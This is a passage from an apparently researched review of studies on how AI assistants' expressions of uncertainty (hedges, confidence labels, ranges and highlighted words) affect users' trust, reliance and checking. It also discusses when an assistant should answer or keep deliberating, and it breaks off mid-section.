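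Some of those reported errors were probably false alarms. The paper describes the percentages for tone as averages over the three types of error, but all three are well below the actual average of about 58%. Participants reported an error in 39.4% of examples with a missing step, 69.0% with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail. The percentages for tone make sense only if they also include the examples with sound reasoning, where 15.5% of participants wrongly reported an error. If hedging makes people suspicious of everything, they will report more errors without being any better at telling good reasoning from bad.

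Tone had almost no effect on trust, which averaged 2.56 out of 7 for the hedged version and 2.70 for the other two. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it. The average for sound reasoning was 3.23, so people who missed an error trusted the system about as much as if there had been none.

Park and colleagues asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error, so they probably looked harder for one than they would when using an assistant at home. The researchers also changed the tone of the whole text, including the correct steps, so words such as "perhaps" couldn't direct readers to the weak point. A user comparing contracts knows which clause to check if the assistant says "I may have misread the bonus clause." The wording in the experiment was closer to "it seems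 that the smaller company might perhaps pay more," which doesn't identify anything specific to check.

Stating a specific doubt could be particularly useful when the reasoning leaves out a step. The researchers examined reasoning from six AI models that can interpret images and found omissions in roughly 56–68% of examples, making them the most common type of error. Participants also found omissions the hardest to notice. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they have to think of a missing fact themselves unless the reasoning includes a statement such as "I have no information about the cost of the new health plan".

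Showing users arguments for and against an answer, as Palod's experiment did, is another way to give them specific grounds for doubt. People who saw these arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted somewhat more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, although both differences could be chance. The arguments did not reveal real indecision, because another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them on request after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, and it wrote objections to right answers as well as wrong ones. The format may help people think critically, but it shouldn't be labeled "still deliberating".

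Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and colleagues that further supports leaving flaws visible. In that study, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in the explanations made them rely less on wrong ones. A contradiction in a trace gives the user a reason to check the answer, which is lost if an editor removes it.

Visible doubt helps only if it appears more often when the answer is likely to be wrong. Models sometimes write "wait" and recheck their work long after their answer has settled, so users who treat every "wait" as a warning will reject some good answers. Letting users respond to the doubt could help them more than just showing it. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Pang and colleagues in which people could inspect and edit a model's reasoning, which made them feel more in control and more aware of the assumptions behind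 it. If the woman with the job offer can see that the assistant has assumed a bonus will be paid every year, she can correct the assumption and ask it to recalculate the pay.

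## Does an assistant lose trust by saying “I am not sure”?

An assistant can still be unsure when it finishes reasoning, and it can say so in its answer, such as "I'm not sure, but the smaller company seems to pay more." Experiments suggest that people are less confident in an answer hedged like this and accept it less often, which is good for them if the answer is wrong. They may also be less willing to use the assistant again.

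*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three groups read answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were correct.

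One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to the start of a random half of the answers, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). They left the rest of each answer unchanged.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy, from 1 to 5 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
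| Wish to use the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer same as the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the AI's answers and their wish to use it, but didn't significantly change how trustworthy they rated it on qualities such as ability and integrity. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Participants also relied on the AI less, giving the same answer as it less often, and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these results.

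The gain in correct answers is surprising, because the hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike and so didn't show which were wrong. They probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Checking gives people a chance to correct wrong answers, and they will usually keep the right ones.

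The table gives a rough idea of how this worked. Because the AI was right half the time, the share of its right answers that people accepted is about the agreement rate plus the correct rate, minus 50%. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted is about the agreement rate minus the correct rate, plus 50%. With first-person hedges, this gives

$$0.748 + 0.728 - 0.5 \approx 0.98 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.748 - 0.728 + 0.5 = 0.52.$$

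Without hedges, the figures are about 0.95 and 0.67. These are estimates, since the published percentages come from a statistical model. But in an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though people still accepted about half of the wrong ones.

The gain also depended on how often the AI was wrong. Half of its answers were wrong, so encouraging people to check them was likely to help them catch errors, and people without the AI did at least as well as any group that had it. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and hedges at random, users have to check about 20 hedged answers to find one error.

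People may trust an uncertain assistant less but talk to it for longer. In *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), a Chinese study of the "dual effects" of expressing uncertainty, 547 people talked to a language model about a controversial scientific topic. Highly uncertain statements lowered their trust in both the information and its source, but their conversations were longer and had more turns. The paper interprets the longer conversations as a desire for more information, but they could also mean that people had not yet received an answer they could use. Conversation length measures engagement rather than reliance, and the results don't show whether anyone made a better decision.

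### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording of a hedge matters, but their results don't show that the word "I" makes the difference. First-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges in several ways, while impersonal hedges did not. When the researchers compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was in how much participants wanted to use the AI.

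The results for individual answers also don't favour the first person. In the impersonal group, participants agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and could be due to chance. Some of the first-person hedges also sounded less certain, because they included "I'd guess", while all the impersonal ones used "it seems like".

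First-person hedges did not make the AI more persuasive in this experiment, although marketing research cited by Kim and colleagues gave reason to expect that they would. In that research, Oba and Berger found that "I feel like" persuades people more than "It feels like". Another concern was that saying "I'm not sure" might win an AI undeserved trust by making it seem more human. That didn't happen either, and participants rated the AI as about equally humanlike with and without hedges.

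In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 participants play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a simulated language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Participants trusted the model most, were most satisfied and played best when it expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not its advice was accurate. The measures of trust, satisfaction and performance don't show how often participants followed the advice.

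The study by Xu and colleagues may not be evidence that assistants should always sound moderately unsure. They describe their medium level as "expressed in plain text", which may mean a statement with no sign of confidence or doubt. If so, the study shows that plain statements did better than both "I'm sure that" and "It could be". A word game also carries little risk, so players had less reason to welcome a warning than someone deciding whether to leave her job.

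### How people turn words into probabilities

A hedge affects a decision through the probability the reader infers from it. If the assistant tells the woman with the job offer that the smaller company "probably" pays more, she has to decide whether that means 60% or 90%.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond to such phrases when they have no other information about the answer. They told 25 participants that an AI agent called Marvin was answering questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the start of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the phrase was confident, and also when it was a plain statement such as "The answer is...". When the phrase was uncertain, they chose to look up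 the answer about 90% of the time.

This part of the study measured only reliance. Participants didn't rate their trust, and they never saw the answers, so their decisions couldn't be correct or incorrect. But the results suggest that an assistant that leaves out its doubts will seem confident even if it never claims to be.

Models often don't express uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, only about 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for such expressions, only 53% of the answers that sounded certain were right. People might therefore rely on nearly all of a model's confident answers even though about half are wrong. However, the reliance and accuracy rates come from different questions, and the reliance rate doesn't show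 how likely people think an answer is to be right. Someone could rely on every confident answer while believing that each has only a 60% chance of being right.

A study announced by UC Irvine (2025) found a similar mismatch between the perceived and actual reliability of AI language tools. According to the university, adding uncertainty phrases to answers can help users judge their accuracy.

People can also interpret the same phrase differently. Each person tends to be consistent, but one may take "fairly confident" to mean 60% and another 85%.

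Giving a number does not fully solve this problem. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about what a confidence score such as "85%" would mean to them. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of the answer came from the source. Several switched between interpretations during their interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a well-calibrated score could make her less careful.

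People also judge a phrase by its context. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a similar game to compare responses to the same phrases from different AI agents, with 50 participants in each of three experiments. Participants relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain than from one that usually sounded unsure. They also relied more on answers to questions involving calculation than on answers about subjects such as law, even when the AI expressed the same confidence.

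A greeting could also weaken the effect of a hedge. Opening with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about 1.7% on average, although it had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Reliance varied by up to 30% with how competent participants thought the agent was, but this is only a correlation. The participants who were most impressed by the agent may have been readier to rely on it anyway. The game hid the agents' answers, so it again measured reliance but not whether people made better decisions. Participants rated qualities such as warmth and competence, but the game did not measure trust directly.

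A developer would therefore have to test its wording for 70% confidence on users of its own product, because it can't look up a phrase that every user will respond to in the same way.

### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

An app can also show confidence outside the text of the answer. Warren and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question, which was about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the screenshot also showed a "high" or "low" confidence label, a confidence level of "85%" or "30%", a more prominent confidence bubble, links to sources, sources with a sentence about how far they agreed, or nothing extra.

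The displays had little effect on trust. Before participants knew whether the answer was right, trust was highest with the plain label and lowest with the percentage, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no display. Most of the eight people interviewed had preferred percentages to labels, so the display people prefer is not necessarily the one that makes them trust a chatbot more.

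Changing the displayed confidence from high to low reduced perceived accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, about the same as the difference between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62). Participants were poor at spotting wrong answers on their own, so an accurate confidence display could have helped them, but they gave it little weight. The displays' effects on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The researchers didn't measure reliance or ask participants to make decisions.

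A display can also mark particular parts of an answer as uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty displays at three levels of detail against no display. Like Kim and colleagues, they used eight difficult medical questions, and the AI was right on half of them. The 192 participants, 48 in each group, could follow links or search the web before they answered.

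One group saw a bar showing the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a separate uncertainty score for each, which the researchers call relation-level uncertainty. The token-level display highlighted individual words in red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answer correct |
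|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Highlighting individual words increased reliance. Participants agreed with the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% without a display. Their acceptance of right answers and of wrong answers each rose by about 6 percentage points, so they became no better at telling the two apart.

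The researchers suggest that the highlighting reassured people. If only a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look safe. But a false statement can contain no unlikely words. Some participants found the red words a useful guide to what to check, and others called them "visual noise".

The diagram of arguments did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They followed links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The paper's figures for clicks differ between sections, so the size of the drop is uncertain. People may have felt that studying the diagram counted as checking, although everything in it came from the same AI. If the assistant gave the woman a neat diagram of reasons for and against the job, with a score beside each, she might not go back to the contracts.

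None of the displays significantly changed participants' overall trust in the AI or how often they answered correctly. Both the single bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own final answers. The paper gives conflicting figures for their confidence in the AI's answers, with the diagram group lowest in one analysis and highest in another.

The three displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word highlights used token probabilities, while the other scores came from prompting the model to rate its confidence, and a diagram looks very different from a bar. The study therefore can't show that fine detail itself makes people rely more on an AI, but it does show that more information about uncertainty can fail to improve decisions and may discourage people from checking.

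### When trust falls but behaviour doesn't change

People who become more suspicious of an assistant may still use its answers in the same way. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found this among 26 NASA researchers, who used an AI tool while editing two AI-written drafts. One draft compared four papers about Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against critics. For one draft, the tool provided ordinary citations. For the other, it split its answers into separate claims and showed which ones the papers supported, which had no support and what the answers had left out.

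The tool gave the researchers specific reasons to doubt the AI, and their trust fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. This did not test hedging, since the tool presented evidence instead of saying how sure it was.

To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated how much of the AI's draft survived the editing:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, removed or replaced}}{\text{length of the longer version}}.$$

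Someone who replaces 50 words in a 200-word draft scores $1 - 50/200 = 0.75$, and someone who changes nothing scores 1. The study ignored common words such as "the". Average reliance was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with the detailed evidence, not a significant difference.

The researchers think checking and rewriting took too much effort for the roughly 20 minutes available per draft. Participants also found the detailed version harder to use. The study was too small to rule out a modest change in behaviour. Its measure also counts words regardless of their importance, so correcting one badly wrong number would hardly change the score. The study didn't assess whether the final texts were more accurate, so we don't know whether the extra suspicion helped.

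Kim's participants could act on their doubts more easily, because they only had to choose between yes and no and could search the web first. A hedge is probably more useful when the user can act on it quickly. The woman can check one doubtful clause in a few minutes, but if the assistant says it is unsure about everything, she has to redo the whole comparison and may just accept it as it is.

### Hedging only when there is reason to

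Critics of hedging argue that users will stop paying attention if an assistant keeps saying it might be wrong. A hedge on every answer, like a "Thinking" label on every reply, also can't help users decide which answers to check.

The table compares three ways of hedging for an invented assistant that gets 70 of 100 answers right. In each case, the user checks every hedged answer and nothing else.

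| The assistant hedges on | Answers to check | Errors found, of 30 | Unhedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100 | 30 | – |
| 35 answers at random | 35 | about 10 | 70% |
| 21 wrong answers and 14 right ones | 35 | 21 | 86% |

Selective hedging helps the user find twice as many errors as random hedging does, for the same amount of checking. She can also rely more safely on the answers without a hedge. If the assistant hedged on everything, she would find every error only by checking all 100 answers, which few people would do.

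Some evidence suggests that an assistant can increase trust by expressing doubt only when it is warranted. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Radensky and colleagues in which a conversational music recommender expressed its confidence with varying accuracy. Accurate expressions of confidence increased trust the most without encouraging over-reliance, although some people may still have rejected good recommendations. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that overconfidence undermines a model's trustworthiness and that models need to signal how confident they are.

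The *REL-A.I* experiments also support hedging selectively. Participants took a mildly cautious phrase more seriously when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain, so an assistant that saves its hedges for doubtful answers may not need to word them strongly. Warren and colleagues cite research in which programmers finished their tasks faster when software highlighted the code they would probably need to edit, and they preferred this version. Marking specific passages doesn't always help, though. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

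The evidence that people ignore constant warnings is less clear. Many of Villavicencio's participants who saw no uncertainty display checked the answers anyway because they already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they would have learned nothing new from a general reminder. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research finding that a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can be effective. In Kim's study, half of the answers had hedges and participants did not ignore them, but each person saw only eight answers. People who read the same hedge every day for months might respond differently.

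Selective hedging has its own risk, because users may treat the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. Kim's experiment offers slight evidence of this. Participants in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. The difference is small and the figures come from separate analyses, so it may mean nothing. Participants in the first-person group showed no such effect. They answered 73.6% of questions correctly when the AI expressed no doubt, compared with 63.9% in the group without hedges. Hearing "I'm not sure" from time to time may have made them more careful in general.

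The risk grows if the model doesn't detect its own errors. In the invented example, 9 wrong answers have no hedge, and the user is least likely to check those. If the model gets the bonus clause wrong without hedging, but hedges on another clause, the woman will spend her time checking that other clause.

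## What happens to trust once users learn whether the answers were right?

In most experiments on hedging, participants rated or used the assistant's answers without learning which ones were right. Outside the laboratory, users sometimes find out, and can then compare how confident the assistant sounded with whether it was right. Studies of human advisers suggest that people trust confident advisers more at first, but hold that confidence against them after discovering errors. A cautious assistant can benefit from this only if its users discover errors.

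### The confidence heuristic

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were and, in the third experiment, how many correct judgments the students believed they had made. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

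Suppose two advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise. One says he is 95% sure of each, the other says 70%, and seven rise. They were right equally often, and the second adviser's odds were accurate, but the first sounded more knowledgeable.

It is often reasonable to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, because people who know more about a subject tend to be more confident about it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people do this only until they have better evidence. Confidence is a poor sign of accuracy in language models, because many of them express high confidence whether or not they are right.

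### When errors come to light

The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment from Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues' *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), in which participants judged a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

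The confident witness's mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the witness could be sure and wrong. In the 2008 study, where participants chose between two opposing witnesses, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Participants favoured witnesses who were confident only when there was reason to be. This judgment seems fairly demanding. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children aged 5 and 6 did not.

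The witnesses were hypothetical, and participants had nothing to lose by believing the wrong one. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, gave 184 people, mostly students, a reason to be accurate. The participants estimated strangers' weights from photographs, received advice, revised their estimates and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. Each had one of four fictional advisers. The confident ones said they were about 95% sure and the unconfident ones about 30% sure. On the first five photographs, the accurate advisers were always right and the inaccurate ones always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Five more photographs followed without confidence ratings or feedback. Participants then rated their adviser's credibility, with higher numbers meaning more credible:

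| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on the first five | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong on the first five | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate adviser and hurt the inaccurate one. But it had no significant effect on how much participants used the advice, which the researchers measured as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}.$$

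In an experiment, participants guessed people's weights and could revise their guesses after hearing an adviser's estimate. The adviser's influence was the fraction of the gap between the first guess and the estimate that the participant closed, so someone who guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 165 would score $15/20 = 0.75$. Influence averaged 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones. Participants thought worse of inaccurate advisers who were confident than of those who were unsure, but relied on both about equally. Inaccurate advisers may have kept considerable influence because participants knew that the advisers had seen a full-body picture and they had not.

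In a second study, with 377 people, some participants always learned whether the advice was right and some never did. The rest could buy that information for one lottery ticket before each of the five photographs.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One lottery ticket each time | 0.77 | 0.54 |

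Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers much more closely than unconfident ones, and whether the advice was right made no difference to how closely they followed it. With free feedback, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could be due to chance.

The result for paid feedback matters most for assistants, because users can usually check an answer if they take the time. Participants bought feedback only about 22% of the times they could. They bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unconfident, so confidence also discouraged people from finding out whether it was justified. The low overall rate may have been sensible, because feedback cost half the most that a participant could earn from one photograph, but the price was the same for both kinds of adviser.

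The advisers in these studies were also extreme cases, either right or wrong five times in a row. Users would see a much less obvious pattern in an assistant that is right 80% of the time.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Advisers may be able to express uncertainty without making the poor first impression that the witness studies might lead us to expect. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the adviser's manner from the content of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event with the help of advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability or called one result "more likely" than another.

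Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that most participants preferred the adviser who included uncertainty when they had to choose, but that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) compared forecasts with and without a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true figure. In all but one of those studies, participants chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with an interval, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

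For the woman with the job offer, this is the difference between "I'm not sure, but the smaller company seems to pay more" and "The smaller company will pay $4,000 to $11,000 more over four years, depending on your bonus." Both answers express uncertainty, but the second also shows that the assistant has worked out how much the pay difference could vary.

Research on public statistics gives a similar result. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could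 be "somewhat higher or lower".

| | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly lowering trust in it or its source. The verbal statement lowered trust in both, but the effect on trust in the source did not recur when the researchers repeated the comparison.

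The verbal statement may have done worse partly because it didn't specify how large the error could be. The numerical range extends only about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas a reader of "somewhat higher or lower" could imagine a much larger error. A second experiment weakens this explanation. Participants did not find the number significantly more certain when it was described as possibly "slightly higher or lower" rather than "a lot higher or lower", and doubling or halving the numerical range had no significant effect on perceived uncertainty either. People seem to have noticed the form of the statement more than the amount of uncertainty in it.

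*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 participants. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source. In the studies of environmental health risks reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

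### Do these findings apply to assistants?

People probably apply the confidence heuristic, which treats confidence as a sign of accuracy, to AI as well. Participants in Zhou's experiment usually relied on an AI agent that sounded confident, although they knew nothing about its record. But people do not always judge software as they judge other people. In Efendić's studies, participants generally rated slow predictions as more accurate when they came from a colleague, but slightly less accurate when they came from an algorithm.

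The findings about ranges and probabilities are harder to apply to AI assistants. Gaertig and Simmons asked about future events that no adviser could know for certain. Users may be less tolerant of "70% likely" when they expect a computer to know the answer, as they would for a sum. A statistics office also calculates its range by a published method, while an assistant may produce a percentage with little basis. Readers in the van der Bles and Kerr studies did not learn whether the figures were right, so those studies show first reactions to uncertainty, not how trust changes over months of use.

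### Five confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied how trust in an AI system changes as people use it. Participants played a 60-round betting game. In each round, they saw a question with an invented premise, the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the result.

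The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time. It showed 45–85% confidence when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. For one group, the researchers inserted five wrong answers with 70–100% confidence after the tenth question, then returned to the normal pattern for the remaining 45. A control group saw the normal pattern throughout.

Bets averaged 5 cents in the group that saw the confident errors and 7 cents in the control group. Comparing each person's bets before and after the errors gives a drop of 1.4 cents. Further groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors:

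| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgments correct, up to question 40 | Judgments correct, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no reliable effect on bets. After five, bets were still low when the game ended, although participants had largely relearned how to tell right answers from wrong ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives 78% correct judgments for the group with five errors and 89% for the control group, so the size of the loss in judgment is unclear.)

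The same rule for reading the AI's confidence worked before and after the errors. Someone who accepted every answer with a confidence above 45% and rejected the rest would have been right about 91% of the time. By the end, participants who had seen five errors came close to that accuracy, but they bet about a fifth less than the control group. They could also bet that an answer was wrong, so the smaller bets don't mean they rejected more answers. The smaller bets show that they were less willing to depend on the confidence figure, even when they read it correctly.

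Users also earned less after seeing the AI express unjustified doubt. Another group saw five right answers given with only 10–40% confidence. Their bets fell less than those of users who saw confident errors, but they earned nearly as little afterwards (4.2 versus 4.0 cents per question). The control group earned 5.2 cents.

Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were all in one kind of question, either trivia or mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. If an assistant is confidently wrong about a notice period, the user may therefore trust its pay calculation less too.

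The whole game took less than 7 minutes on average, so the 45 questions after the errors lasted about 5 minutes. That is long enough to show that a run of good answers doesn't restore trust at once, but not whether the distrust would last until the next day. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that gaps between uses might weaken the distrust. Participants also saw the errors one after another and learned the result of every bet, while few users of a real assistant get such complete feedback.

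### How often do users check?

Biswas and Lin studied users' replies in real conversations, counting only those that engaged with a claim or recommendation someone could check. Users questioned or disputed the answer in an estimated 28.7% of these replies. After users accepted an answer, their next reply was a check 8.2% of the time and a challenge 10.1% of the time.

These figures could be too low, because the records don't include web searches or other checks outside the chat. They also leave out every answer the user didn't reply to. But many of the recorded checks would not have revealed an error, because a question such as "Are you sure?" only brings another answer from the same model.

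The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% contained wording that suggested support from research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably nearer 21%, because the software that detected such wording was often mistaken. The 1.3% may be too low, because some records may have lost links that users saw on the screen. Users were only slightly more likely to check an answer after uncertain wording. The odds that they checked it rather than accepted it were about 10% higher, which would raise a rate of 8 in 100 to roughly 9.

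Averages also hide large differences between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). This may be because faulty code fails when users run it, so they learn of the error without any effort.

For many other questions, the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, distinguishes the uncertainty in a situation from the uncertainty that the AI adds. A driver's earnings vary anyway, so one bad evening does not show that the AI's advice was wrong. Similarly, a difficult first year at the smaller company would not show the woman that her assistant had misjudged the offer, because she will never know how the same year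 would have gone in her old job.

### Two assistants and one check in ten

An invented example shows how rare checks affect an honest assistant's reputation. Two assistants each get 70 of 100 answers right. The first says it is 95% sure of every answer. The second says it is 90% sure of 50 answers and gets 45 of them right, and says it is 50% sure of the other 50 and gets 25 right. A user asks both the same questions and checks a random tenth of each assistant's answers.

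| Per 100 answers | Always confident | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 30 |
| Answers checked | 10 | 10 |
| Errors found, on average | 3 | 3 |
| Found errors with a stated confidence of 90% or more | 3 | 0.5 |

The two assistants look equally accurate to her. The last row has the evidence for the calibrated one, but she will notice it only if she remembers how sure each assistant was when it made a mistake.

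That evidence also takes time to build up. After 20 answers from the confident assistant, she has checked two, and the chance that both were right is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. Until she finds an error, the confidence heuristic leads her to trust that assistant more. On average, she finds its first error after about 33 answers and its fifth after about 167, whereas participants in Dhuliawala's game saw five confident errors in a row.

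She may also check the two assistants at different rates. Participants in the experiment by Sah and colleagues bought feedback about 2.5 times as often from unconfident advisers. If she checks 25 of the calibrated assistant's answers and 10 of the other's, she finds on average 7.5 errors from the first and 3 from the second. If she sensibly uses all 25 checks on answers marked "50% sure", she finds 12.5. She catches far more mistakes with the calibrated assistant's help, but if she judges the assistants by counting those mistakes, she will conclude that it is the less reliable one.

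## When should an assistant answer at once, give a provisional answer, ask a question or wait?

An assistant with only 70% confidence in its answer can give it anyway, keep working or ask the user for help. As a basic rule, it should deliberate further when the expected improvement in the answer justifies the delay.

### Putting a price on waiting

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to the user and a wrong one costs her 10. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected value is

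$$V = 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

At 70% accuracy, the answer is worth 4 points. If further reasoning would raise accuracy to 85%, the answer would be worth 7, so waiting is better for the user if the delay itself takes away less than 3 points.

The assistant should apply this rule to the next stretch of thinking, because the first few seconds may bring most of the benefit. Suppose accuracy is 82% for an immediate answer, 84.4% after 10 seconds and 85% after a minute, and we deduct 0.2 points for every 10 seconds the user waits. Thinking for the full minute gains 3 points of accuracy and loses 1.2 for the delay, so it beats answering at once by 1.8 points. Stopping after 10 seconds beats it by 2.2 points, because the other 50 seconds add only 0.6 points of accuracy and lose 1 for the delay.

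An overconfident assistant will stop too early. More thinking can add at most $20(1-p)$ points, so an assistant that estimates its chance of being right at 95% will expect to gain at most 1 point. If it is actually right 70% of the time, stopping could lose the 3 points in the example. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring how much extra reasoning has helped on similar questions, instead of relying on the model's own estimate.

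The assistant also has to guess how much a delay matters to the user. Waiting a minute makes almost no difference if the user's deadline is two days away, but it makes a big difference if their employer is on the phone.

### Urgency and reversibility

A provisional answer lets the user act now and change course later. Whether that is better than waiting depends on how urgent the matter is and how easily she can reverse her decision.

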